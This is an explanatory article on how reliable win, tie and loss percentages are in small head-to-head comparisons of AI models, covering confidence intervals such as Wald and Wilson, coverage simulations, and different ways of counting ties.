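# Statistical reliability of win, tie and loss percentages in small head-to-head comparisons of AI models

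## What a head-to-head record measures

In a head-to-head comparison, two AI models do the same tasks and a judge decides which output is better on each one. The results are how often each model won and how often they tied. The method suits work that has no answer key, such as a legal memo or a slide deck, because a judge can often tell which of two memos is better without being able to score either one. Many comparisons use only a few dozen tasks, so luck can account for much of the gap between two models.

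### From one task to a record

Suppose models A and B are given the same files and asked to draft a reply to a customer who disputes an invoice. A judge reads both replies without knowing which model wrote which, and decides whether A wins, A loses, or the two tie. The judge can be a person, a program that runs checks, or another language model. For example, the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, describes a test of office work in which a language model compares two submissions for the same task and returns either the one it prefers or a tie.

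Suppose the evaluator repeats this comparison on 40 tasks, and A wins 18, ties 10 and loses 12. Those three counts are the record, and dividing each by 40 gives 45% wins, 25% ties and 30% losses. Each task accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so changing one verdict from a loss to a win would increase A's lead over B from 15 points to 20.

A reader of such a record needs to know how noisy it is, how the evaluator handled ties, and whether it justifies ranking one model above the other. The handling of ties alone can change the reported percentage a good deal. A's 18 wins give it a score of 45% if ties count as non-wins, 60% if the evaluator drops them, and 70% if they count as wins.

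A record also leaves out the size of each victory. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 100 software tasks, scored each attempt with partial credit, and counted the tasks on which one model outscored another. Qwen 3.8 Max beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 64 tasks, tied on 4 and lost on 32, yet their average scores differed by only 1 point out of 100. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 0.3 points more than Grok 4.6, but won 45 tasks against it and lost 49. This can happen when one model wins more often but by smaller margins. A win share measures how often a model did better, so anyone who wants to know how much better also needs the scores, if there are any.

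### Observed percentages and true rates

The 45% describes A's results on 40 particular tasks. Most readers want to know A's true win rate, which is how often A would beat B on tasks of that kind in general, including tasks nobody has written yet. Measuring it exactly would take an unlimited supply of such tasks, so nobody ever observes it. Even if the true rate were exactly 45%, a fresh set of 40 tasks would usually give some number of wins other than 18.

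*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases its statistics for AI evaluation on the assumption that test questions are a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions. This makes it possible to estimate the skill behind a score and the precision of that estimate. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, criticizes the field for mostly reporting evaluation results as if they were exact measurements, and states that a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise even on a benchmark of a few thousand items.

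Some evaluators care only about the tasks they tested. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because an estimate of generalized accuracy has to allow for chance in which questions were included.

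The choice of tasks can account for more of the uncertainty in a score than variation between runs. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran each model five times on every task. Rerunning the models on the same 100 tasks moved a score by roughly 0.4 to 1.9 points either way. Allowing for a different but equally reasonable choice of tasks widened the margin to between 3.3 and 5.5 points.

The usual formulas for uncertainty in a head-to-head record assume something close to a random draw of tasks, but real task sets are rarely chosen that way. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose their final 100 tasks because current models found them hard, so their results apply to hard tasks of that sort and not to everyday coding. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) points out that assumptions about sampling are easy to write down and difficult to satisfy or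 check. The formulas account only for chance variation in which tasks are drawn. If an evaluator took all 40 tasks from the one department where model A does especially well, no formula applied to the record would reveal it.

### Standard error, confidence interval, p-value and power

Statisticians describe the noise in an estimate with a handful of terms, and surveys keep finding that people misread them, trained researchers included.

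The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value when chance is the only source of error. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, explains it with a study of 36 people whose blood sugar averaged 106 mg/dL. If the study were repeated many times with a new group of 36 people from the same city, the averages would scatter around the city's true average, and the standard error is the standard deviation of those averages. It can be estimated from a single study by dividing the standard deviation of the individual readings, here 30, by the square root of the number of people. This gives 5, and when Habibzadeh simulated 10,000 repeats, he got 5.01. In a head-to-head record, the tasks take the place of the people and the win share takes the place of the average. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes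 four times as many tasks. The usual mistake is to confuse the standard error with the standard deviation, which describes how much individual results vary and is always larger. The tutorial *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* ranks this mistake among the most common data-entry errors in medical reviews.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. With plenty of data, an analyst can go 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which gives about 96 to 116 for the blood-sugar study. Any particular range either contains the true value or does not, so the 95% describes how often the method succeeds over repeated samples, though people usually misread it as the probability that this one range contains the true value. To give a probability for one range, an analyst has to assume which true values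 were plausible beforehand.

Most people, including researchers, misread confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians read these quantities. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about an interval, and about 2% rejected all six. One of the statements was that "we can be 95% confident" that the true average lies in the range, and Habibzadeh explains intervals in almost the same words. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire, so the 2% figure may understate how many people understand intervals. A more important mistake in practice is expecting 95% of repeat studies to produce estimates inside the first study's interval. Greenland and colleagues put the figure at 83% for two studies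 of equal precision, even when neither is flawed.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if all the test's assumptions hold, usually including the assumption that the two models are equally good. When Vrdoljak and colleagues compared their top two models, Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra on 53 tasks, tied on 6 and lost on 41, with an average lead of 3.6 points. The p-value for that lead was 0.20, so two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Researchers usually call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or lower, and this one is well above that threshold.

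A p-value is calculated by assuming that the models are equal, so a p-value of 0.20 does not mean there is a 20% chance that they are, though people often read it that way. Nor does a large p-value prove a draw. When the task set is small, a large p-value is compatible with a wide range of true differences, some of them large enough to matter. *VeriContest* (2026), a test of writing code together with proofs that the code is correct, reports a p-value of 0.45 between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the proof-writing task, and adds that such results "do not imply that the models are equivalent".

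Power is the probability, calculated before a study, that a test will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. It rises with the number of tasks and the size of the difference. The usual misreading is that a non-significant result from a test with 90% power leaves only a 10% chance that the models really differ. The 10% is the share of many such studies that would miss a difference of the stated size, not the probability that one study's conclusion is wrong. Power also helps to explain why evaluations seem to contradict each other. Greenland and colleagues give the example of two studies of a real effect, each with 80% power. Both detect it 64% of the time, and only one does 32% of the time, which readers then take for a conflict. Two laboratories running the same comparison of two models that really differ, each with 80% power, would seem to disagree just as often by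 chance.

### Why the task sets are small

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes why evaluators often cannot reduce noise by adding tasks. The large older benchmarks mostly hold fairly simple questions, and many models have come close to the top score on them. Testing specialist work requires experts to write and label the material, so evaluators end up with tens or hundreds of examples. One set of 510 labelled contracts took an estimated $2 million worth of work by law students and experienced attorneys. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath, a set of about 300 research-level mathematics problems, and some of its 23 categories contain fewer than three problems. Reporting results by category also leaves small samples in larger benchmarks.

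Artificial Analysis now scores the strongest models on test sets such as 40 science problems, 66 command-line tasks and 91 office tasks. For their software test, Vrdoljak and colleagues worked with 39 engineers and kept 100 tasks, which 17 of the engineers wrote. These 17 had to supply a working solution and a grading program for each task, and a senior engineer then checked all three parts.

Judging also takes time. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, a task takes an expert about seven hours to do and a comparison takes more than an hour to grade (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). At that grading rate, comparing one pair of models on 40 tasks would take more than 40 expert hours, and comparing all 21 pairs among seven models would take more than 840.

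### Direct comparison and comparison through a baseline

An evaluator can reduce the number of judgments by comparing every model with one common opponent, or baseline. Seven models then need seven sets of judgments instead of 21. GDPval works like this, with a human professional's work as the baseline. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, an expert sees the task and two unlabelled deliverables, one from the model and one from a person, and the outcome is a win, tie or loss against the human. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks, but its judges compare the models' outputs with each other.

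Comparing two models directly measures something different from comparing each with a human expert. If A beats the expert on 45% of tasks and B does so on 40%, those results don't establish that A would beat B, because no judge compared A's work with B's. If both models beat the expert on the same 20 tasks out of 40 and lose on the other 20, their records against the expert are identical, but A's output could still be better than B's on all 40.

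Drug companies may prefer not to test a new drug against the best existing one, so medical statisticians have long had to compare drugs without a direct trial. The review *Indirect Comparisons* explains that when separate trials have compared drug A with drug C and drug B with drug C, a researcher can estimate the gap between A and B from the two results. The variance of the estimated gap (the square of its standard error) is the sum of the two trials' variances, so it is double that of one direct trial. Matching the precision of one direct trial therefore takes four trials, two comparing A with C and two comparing B with C. *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis* gives the same ratio for equal-sized trials. The ratio may not hold exactly for AI models that share the same tasks and human answers, because part of the error is then common to both comparisons.

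The estimate also depends on C being the same in both trials. *Consistency and inconsistency in network meta-analysis* notes that nobody can check whether an indirect result reflects the real difference without further data, such as a trial that compares the two directly. This may be a problem when C is a human baseline. If model A faced one group of accountants last year and model B faced a stronger group this year, B's lower win rate may be due to the stronger accountants.

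## How much a win rate from a few dozen tasks varies by chance

The record in the worked example has 10 ties, which later sections cover, and 30 decisive tasks. Model A won 18 of the decisive tasks, or 60%. Below, n is the number of decisive tasks, p is A's true win rate on such tasks, and p̂ (read "p-hat") is the observed win rate, here 0.60.

### The standard error of a win rate

Score each decisive task 1 if A wins and 0 if A loses. In the long run the scores average p. A win lies 1 − p above that average and a loss lies p below it, so the average squared distance, which is the variance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p². This simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add, so the number of wins in n tasks has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the number of wins by n to get a win rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

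standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 30 tasks and a win rate of 60%, the standard error is √(0.24/30), or about 8.9 percentage points. It changes slowly near 50% (9.1 points at 50%, 8.4 at 30% or 70%), so the value at 50% is a fair guide for any close match. The table gives the standard error at 50% for several task counts, along with the 95% half-width, which is 1.96 standard errors. The last column gives the chance that a model with a true win rate of 55% does not come out ahead.

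| Decisive tasks | Standard error at 50% (points) | 95% half-width (points) | Chance that a 55% model is level or behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 | 22 | 41% |
| 30 | 9.1 | 18 | 36% |
| 50 | 7.1 | 14 | 28% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 10 | 18% |
| 400 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3 | under 0.1% |

The half-widths apply to the win rate, but readers often look at the lead, which changes by twice as much as the win rate when a win switches from one model to the other. A's 60% to 40% lead is therefore 20 points, give or take about 35.

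A true rate of 55% means that A beats B on an average of 11 of every 20 decisive tasks, a difference many users would care about. The probability that a model with this rate wins exactly k of 30 tasks is C(30, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(30 − k), where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tasks it wins. Summing this for 0 to 14 wins gives a 23.1% chance that the better model finishes behind. The chance of a tie at 15 wins each is 12.4%. An evaluator who looks for a winner after 30 decisive tasks will therefore fail to pick the better model 35.5% of the time. The same model has a 35.9% chance of winning 18 or more, so a record at least as good as A's is about as likely as one showing no lead.

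All of this assumes that the tasks are independent. Judgments that share a prompt are not independent, and treating them as separate tasks makes intervals too narrow. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models reason in games, intervals that allowed for shared prompts were a median of 4.1 times wider. Pooling repeated runs can also give intervals of the wrong width. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a finding from code evaluation that pooling all the runs gave an interval about twice as wide as it should be for the problems tested and about half as wide as it should be for new ones.

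### Four intervals for 18 wins out of 30

The simplest interval puts the observed rate into the standard error formula and goes 1.96 standard errors either side. Statisticians call it the Wald interval:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

If a model wins 18 of 30 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 42.5% to 77.5%. This calculation relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results closely follow a bell curve.

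The weak step is putting in the observed rate. The standard error depends on the true rate, which nobody knows. Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 gets around this by giving every candidate for the true rate its own standard error. A candidate p stays in the interval if the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With z = 1.96, they are:

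(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval for 18 wins in 30 tasks runs from 42.3% to 75.4%. With z = 1.96, z² is 3.84, and the first term of the numerator is 0.60 + 3.84/60 = 0.664. The square root is √(0.008 + 0.00107) = 0.0952, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.187. The denominator is 1 + 3.84/30 = 1.128. The ends of the interval are (0.664 − 0.187)/1.128 and (0.664 + 0.187)/1.128.

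The interval ends at 42.3% and 75.4% because the observed 60% is 1.96 standard errors from each. If the true rate were 42.3%, the standard error would be 9.0 points. If it were 75.4%, the standard error would be only 7.9 points, so the upper end is closer to 60% than the lower end is. This shifts the interval slightly towards 50%. *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) gives a shortcut based on this shift, which is to add two wins and two losses to the record and then use the Wald formula. For A, this means 20 wins out of 34, which again gives 42.3% to 75.4%.

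The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. For 18 wins in 30 tasks, it runs from 40.6% to 77.3%. If A's true win rate were 40.6%, A would win 18 or more of the 30 tasks only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 77.3%, A would win 18 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

The last of the four is Bayesian. It first assumes that every true rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely (a uniform prior), then updates on the record. The result is a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible rates whose shape depends on two numbers, the wins plus one and the losses plus one. The middle 95% of the curve runs from 42.2% to 75.5%. For anyone who accepts the prior, A's true rate has a 95% probability of being in that range and an 86% probability of being above 50%. The 86% is less trustworthy for a reader who thinks two leading models are usually close, because the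 uniform prior treats a true rate of 95% as just as likely as one of 50%.

| Interval | Formula for W wins and L losses, n = W + L | 18 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) | 42.5% to 77.5% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | Solutions of the quadratic above | 42.3% to 75.4% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 2.5th percentile of Beta(W, L + 1) to 97.5th percentile of Beta(W + 1, L) | 40.6% to 77.3% | 83.2% to 100% |
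| Beta, uniform prior | 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of Beta(W + 1, L + 1) | 42.2% to 75.5% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The choice hardly matters for A's record, because 50% is well inside all four ranges. The 30 decisive tasks therefore don't rule out that B is the better model.

### Twenty wins out of twenty

The choice of interval matters a great deal for lopsided records. If A wins all 20 decisive tasks, the observed rate is 1, so p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the Wald interval has zero width, as if 20 tasks had proved that A always wins. But a model that wins 90% of the time would sweep 20 tasks about 12% of the time. The other three intervals are much more sensible because they extend down to about 84%.

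The Wald interval can also extend past 100% when a score is just short of perfect. With 20 tasks, this happens for scores of 17, 18 and 19, and the interval for 19 runs from 85% to 105%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real evaluations. When they computed Wald intervals for language models on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-problem mathematics competition, some collapsed to a point and others extended outside the possible range.

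The collapse also makes the interval miss the true rate more often than its stated confidence level implies. If a model with a true win rate of 90% is tested on 20 tasks, the Wald interval contains 90% when the model wins 14 to 19 of them, which happens 87.6% of the time. Nearly all the misses occur when the model wins all 20. The Wilson interval contains 90% when the model wins 16 to 20, which happens 95.7% of the time.

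### How often each interval contains the true rate

An interval's coverage is how often it contains the true rate, which can differ from its stated confidence level. Nobody can measure coverage on a real benchmark, because the true rate is unknown, so Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with true rates they had set. They drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets of each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 datasets in all. They built intervals on every dataset by several methods, at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. Five repeats with different random seeds changed the coverage figures by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

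At small sample sizes, Wald intervals contained the true rate much less often than stated, and at 100 items the 95% intervals still contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to the stated level throughout. Clopper–Pearson intervals contained the true rate more often than stated and were wider than necessary.

This design favors the Beta interval because the simulated true rates came from exactly the distribution that its prior assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried true rates clustered around the middle, near the top and near the bottom. In those tests, the Beta intervals were too wide on small datasets, but this problem shrank fairly quickly as the datasets grew.

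The 92.5% figure is close to the 92.2% that Agresti and Coull got much earlier for the Wald interval at 100 items. They calculated coverage exactly, without simulation, and averaged it over all true rates. At 30 items they got 87.5%, so an interval labelled 95% missed the true rate two and a half times as often as it should.

The same study points out that the Wilson interval is narrower than the Wald interval whenever the observed rate is between 15% and 85%, yet it contains the true rate more often on average. The main problem with the Wald interval is therefore its position. It is always centered on the observed rate, so when chance moves that rate towards 0 or 100%, the interval moves with it and shrinks.

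The bootstrap is another popular method. The analyst draws 30 verdicts at random from the 30 observed ones, putting each back before drawing the next, and records the win rate. After thousands of repeats, the middle 95% of those win rates becomes the interval. The bootstrap doesn't assume a bell curve, but even with the 10,000 repeats Bowyer and colleagues gave it, it did badly for much the same reason as Wald. Every resample comes from the observed verdicts, so the method treats the observed rate as the true one. If A won 20 of 20, every resample is also 20 wins, and the interval is again 100% to 100%.

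Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran separate simulations for small AI evaluations and reached the same conclusion about the bootstrap. The table shows his results alongside the exact figures from Agresti and Coull.

| Nominal 95% interval | Calculated by | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | Agresti and Coull | 81.9% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 92.2% |
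| Wilson | Agresti and Coull | 95.3% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | Agresti and Coull | 98.0% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 96.5% |
| Wald | Arawjo | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Bootstrap | Arawjo | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% |
| Wilson | Arawjo | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% |

The two sets of Wald figures differ because seven of Arawjo's 12 true rates were at or below 10%, or at or above 90%, where Wald intervals perform worst. When he drew small samples from real benchmark results instead, coverage at 30 items was 90.7% for Wald and 95.6% for Wilson. He advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, but researchers still use them for pass/fail results on samples not much larger than that. *Harness the Memory* (2026), which compares memory systems for AI agents, reports bootstrap intervals for success rates on 134 games. It bases no claim on a 4.5-point gap that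 lies inside those intervals.

### Coverage in a close match

Most of these failures occur at rates near 0 or 100%, while win rates between two good models are usually somewhere in the middle, so it is reasonable to ask whether the failures matter for a 60% win rate.

The 95% Wald interval is unreliable even when the true win rate is 50%, the most favourable case. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates the interval's exact coverage, meaning how often it contains the true rate. Adding tasks can lower the coverage, which is 95.1% with 17 tasks but 90.4% with 18, and 95.7% with 30 but 91.9% with 40.

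The jumps happen because wins come in whole numbers. With 40 decisive tasks, the Wald interval includes 50% if the model wins 15 to 25 of them, which happens 91.9% of the time when the two models are equally good. The Wilson interval also includes 50% for 14 and 26 wins, which raises its coverage to 96.2%. With 30 tasks, both intervals include 50% for the same scores, 10 to 20 wins, so their coverage at 50% is identical. How well the Wald interval does in a close match therefore depends on the number of tasks, in a way that is hard to predict without doing the calculation.

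Textbooks usually offer a rule of thumb, for example that the Wald interval is safe if the expected numbers of wins and losses are both at least 5 or 10. With 40 tasks and a true rate of 50%, both numbers are 20, but coverage is only 91.9%. Brown and colleagues looked at 11 popular textbooks and concluded that readers shouldn't trust their rules.

### The case for the Wald interval on large task sets

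Bowyer and colleagues accept that the Wald interval is usually good enough when its assumptions hold, and that they often do on large benchmarks. They agree that CLT methods work well with thousands of items. But they argue that an evaluator gains nothing by staying with Wald, because the alternatives are just as easy to use, do no worse on large sets and do much better on small ones. They add that nobody can say in advance how many items are "large enough", because it depends on the case. They say they worded their title ("fewer than a few hundred") to avoid suggesting a fixed cut-off.

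Their answer seems right. On a large set the two intervals are almost the same. For 180 wins out of 300, Wald gives 54.5% to 65.5% and Wilson gives 54.4% to 65.4%. Calculations by Brown and colleagues also support the point about cut-offs. For an event with a true rate of 0.5%, the Wald interval's coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials and then falls to 79.2% at 592. An evaluator measuring rare failures could therefore have several hundred results and still get an unreliable interval.

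In the same paper, Bowyer and colleagues also address the objections that Bayesian intervals take more computing and depend on the choice of prior. The extra computing is trivial, since their slowest calculation took about 200 milliseconds. The choice of prior is a more serious problem because it can be arbitrary and can bias the result. A prior that reflects real knowledge about the models can give tighter intervals, but they keep the uniform prior to avoid these problems.

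### Which interval to use

The Wilson interval is the best default for a proportion, such as a win rate over decisive tasks. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or the Beta interval. For 40 or fewer trials, Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or a version of the Beta interval with a slightly different prior. Arawjo's software package uses Wilson by default for pass/fail data and gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

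Agresti and Coull found that Wilson's coverage falls to about 84% in narrow bands of true rates very close to 0 and 100%. At 30 items, the true rates at which coverage drops below 90% make up only 0.6% of the possible range. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls all the options except Wald reasonable, but prefers the shortcut of adding two wins and two losses because its coverage never dropped below 92.5% in the tests, against a low of 89% for Wilson. For a record between two closely matched models, the shortcut and the full Wilson formula give nearly the same answer, as they did for 18 of 30.

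The extra width of a Clopper–Pearson interval is justified when someone needs a guarantee that coverage will never fall below 95%, whatever the true rate, perhaps for a safety requirement or a contract. Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" for ordinary use.

Some recent AI benchmark papers already use Wilson intervals. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which studies passes that agents did not earn, uses them because its task sets are small and many of its rates are close to zero. *LEAF* (2026), a robot benchmark with 40 tasks in three versions each, calculates them over all 120 results but compares models with a statistical test that keeps the three versions of each task together.

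SciPy, a free Python library, computes both the Wilson and the Clopper–Pearson interval in a line or two of code. An evaluator should also publish the counts so that readers can apply other methods. A's result would then read "18 wins in 30 decisive tasks (60%; 95% Wilson interval 42% to 75%), with 10 further tasks tied".

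## What to do with ties when summarising a record

The 60% win rate in the previous section leaves out the 10 tied tasks, a quarter of the record. There are several ways to include them.

### Seven summaries of one record

The table gives seven common summaries of A's 18–10–12 record and of the same record from B's side, 12–10–18.

| Summary | Formula | A | B | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
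| Raw win rate | W/n | 45% | 30% | How often the model's output is strictly better |
| Decisive win rate | W/(W + L) | 60% | 40% | How often the model wins when the judge sees a difference |
| Half-credit win rate | (W + T/2)/n | 57.5% | 42.5% | How often the model would win if a coin flip settled every tie |
| Win-or-tie rate | (W + T)/n | 70% | 55% | How often the model's output is at least as good |
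| Net margin | (W − L)/n | +15 points | −15 points | How many more tasks in 100 the model wins than loses |
| Win ratio | W/L | 1.5 | 0.67 | Wins per loss |
| Win odds | (W + T/2)/(L + T/2) | 1.35 | 0.74 | The half-credit rate expressed as odds |

All seven summaries put A ahead, because in each one the model with more wins gets the better figure. They differ on how far ahead A is, and two of them are misleading if only A's figure is given. A's raw win rate of 45% looks like a losing score without B's 30%, and its win-or-tie rate of 70% looks like a very large lead without B's 55%. The two models' raw win rates add up to 75% and their win-or-tie rates to 125%, so 50% is not the break-even point for either summary. It is the break-even point for the decisive and half-credit rates, because the two models' figures always add up to 100%.

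The best summary depends on the decision. If a company already uses B and switching would cost money, the net margin is useful because the company needs to know how often A's work would be better and how often it would be worse. If A is much cheaper than B, the company may only need A's work to be at least as good, which is what the win-or-tie rate measures. The half-credit rate, which counts a tie as half a win for each side, suits someone with no reason to favour either model. The decisive win rate covers only the tasks on which the judge saw a difference, so it is a poor guide to how often the choice of model matters.

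Some simple algebra connects these figures. The half-credit rate is 50% plus half the net margin D, here 50 + 7.5. The decisive win rate is 50% plus the edge δ, here 10 points. The net margin depends on the edge and the tie rate t:

D = 2δ(1 − t) = 2 × 10 × 0.75 = 15 points

For a given edge, more ties mean a smaller net margin. The half-credit rate is therefore never further from 50% than the decisive rate.

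### The win ratio and win odds in clinical trials

The last two rows of the table come from medicine, where statisticians have argued about ties for years. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024) explain the win ratio in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*. The analyst pairs every patient on the new treatment with every control patient and compares them on the most serious outcome first. If one patient died sooner, the other wins. If neither died, the one who stayed out of hospital longer wins. If neither went to hospital, the pair is a tie. The win ratio is the number of wins for the treatment divided by the number of losses.

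In the PARTNER trial, which tested a heart valve fitted through a catheter, the win ratio was 1.87 and 11.7% of pairs were ties. Treated patients therefore won 65% of the pairs that were not tied. The net margin, which trial statisticians call the win difference or net benefit, was 26.8 points. The implied win odds are about 1.73, fairly close to the win ratio.

The win ratio and win odds differ much more when most patients have no event. *Win statistics applied to registry-based randomized clinical trials* reanalyses five heart trials in which 75% to 92% of pairs were ties. In IAMI, a trial of flu vaccination after a heart attack, the win ratio was 1.40 and the win odds were 1.04. With 88% of pairs tied, a win ratio of 1.40 means that about 7% of pairs were wins and 5% were losses. Adding half the ties to each side gives 51% against 49%. The p-value was 0.04 for both measures, so the choice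 between them changed the apparent size of the benefit but not the strength of the evidence.

Researchers disagree about whether the win ratio's exclusion of ties is a flaw. Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, list ignoring ties among its fallacies. *Predicting Win‐Loss Probabilities for Composite Time‐to‐Event Outcomes* describes the win ratio as limited as a relative measure because a pair can end in neither a win nor a loss. Pocock and colleagues think that publishing the win difference next to the win ratio solves the problem. They advise against the win odds, which they feel "lacks insight".

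Their advice makes sense for AI comparisons too, because the whole record can be calculated from the win ratio and the net margin unless the two models won equally often. A has a win ratio of 1.5 and a net margin of 15 points, so its loss rate is 15/(1.5 − 1) = 30%, its win rate is 1.5 × 30 = 45%, and its tie rate is 25%. The win odds give no information beyond the net margin D, because they equal (1 + D)/(1 − D), which for A is 1.15/0.85 = 1.35.

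The confidence intervals from these trials do not carry over directly to head-to-head AI comparisons, where each task supplies one pair of outputs. PARTNER compared each of the 179 patients in one group with all 179 in the other, so every patient appears in 179 of the 32,041 pairs. The closest medical equivalent to the AI comparison is the matched win ratio, which trials rarely use.

### How the choice of summary can reverse a ranking

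How an evaluator counts ties cannot change which model is ahead in a direct comparison, but it can change how models rank by their records against a common baseline. Suppose models X and Y each face the same human professional on 100 tasks. X wins 50 and loses 50, while Y wins 30, ties 60 and loses 10. X has the higher win rate, but Y ranks higher if the evaluator drops ties or counts each as half a win.

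| Summary | X (50–0–50) | Y (30–60–10) | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 50% | 30% | X |
| Decisive win rate | 50% | 75% | Y |
| Half-credit win rate | 50% | 60% | Y |
| Win-or-tie rate | 50% | 90% | Y |
| Net margin | 0 | +20 points | Y |
| Win ratio | 1.0 | 3.0 | Y |
| Win odds | 1.0 | 1.5 | Y |

X leads only on the raw win rate, but that is the right measure for some uses. An editor who always has the professional's version available, and uses the model's version only when it is better, should choose X, because the editor gains on 50 tasks with X and on 30 with Y. A manager who hands the work to a model without checking it should choose Y, because the results are worse than the professional's on 10 tasks with Y and on 50 with X.

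The decisive and half-credit rates can also rank two models differently. A model with 65 wins, 35 losses and no ties scores 65% on both, which puts it ahead of Y on the half-credit rate (60%) but behind Y on the decisive rate (75%). GDPval's headline figure is a win-or-tie rate against human experts, a measure that favours models that tie often, like Y.

### Where ties come from

Sometimes two outputs are equally good. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from UltraFeedback, a collection of model answers that GPT-4 scored for quality. Two answers to a question about Ninette de Valois's profession both described her as a ballet dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet, and both scored 8.5. A version of the dataset that allows only "preferred" and "dispreferred" still labels one of them as better. In the full collection, 17.0% of pairs have identical scores.

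A tie may also reflect the task. Two models asked for the boiling point of water will both get it right, and that tie is no evidence about which one writes better legal memos.

Unless the judge can record the difference, a tie could mean that both models succeeded or that both failed. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. The site's data release (Arena, 2025) treats "tie" and "both bad" as different votes. AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a Stanford version of arena data, scores a tie as 0.5 and a "both bad" vote as 0, the same as a loss. Suppose A and B both failed on 4 of their 10 tied tasks. Under this scoring, A's half-credit rate falls from 57.5% to 52.5% and B's falls from 42.5% to 37.5%. The gap stays at 15 points, but A's win-or-tie rate of 70% would include four tasks that it failed.

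Coarse scores produce ties between outputs that the judge could have separated. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied judges that pick the best of several answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, one answer at a time, but used only about 20 different values. As a result, 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied, compared with only 16% in the reference labels that Landesberg used as the standard of quality.

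Landesberg then compared two ways of using the same judge on 7,000 pairs. When the judge scored each answer separately, the scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs. When it saw both answers together and could choose either one or a tie, it called a tie on only 3.9%. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores had tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, the judge that saw both answers together chose a side 97.9% of the time and was 78.5% accurate. Its accuracy was 66.3% where the reference labels were close together and 94.1% where they were far apart. The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones that set a normal answer against a deliberately unhelpful one. Even so, much of the tying seems to have come from the scoring scale.

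In the same study, a judge's accuracy score depended on how ties were counted. GPT-5's separate scores agreed with the reference labels on 67.6% of the pairs that did not tie (equivalent to a decisive rate). Counting each unresolved tie as half right (equivalent to a half-credit rate) reduced this to 55.2%, not far above guessing.

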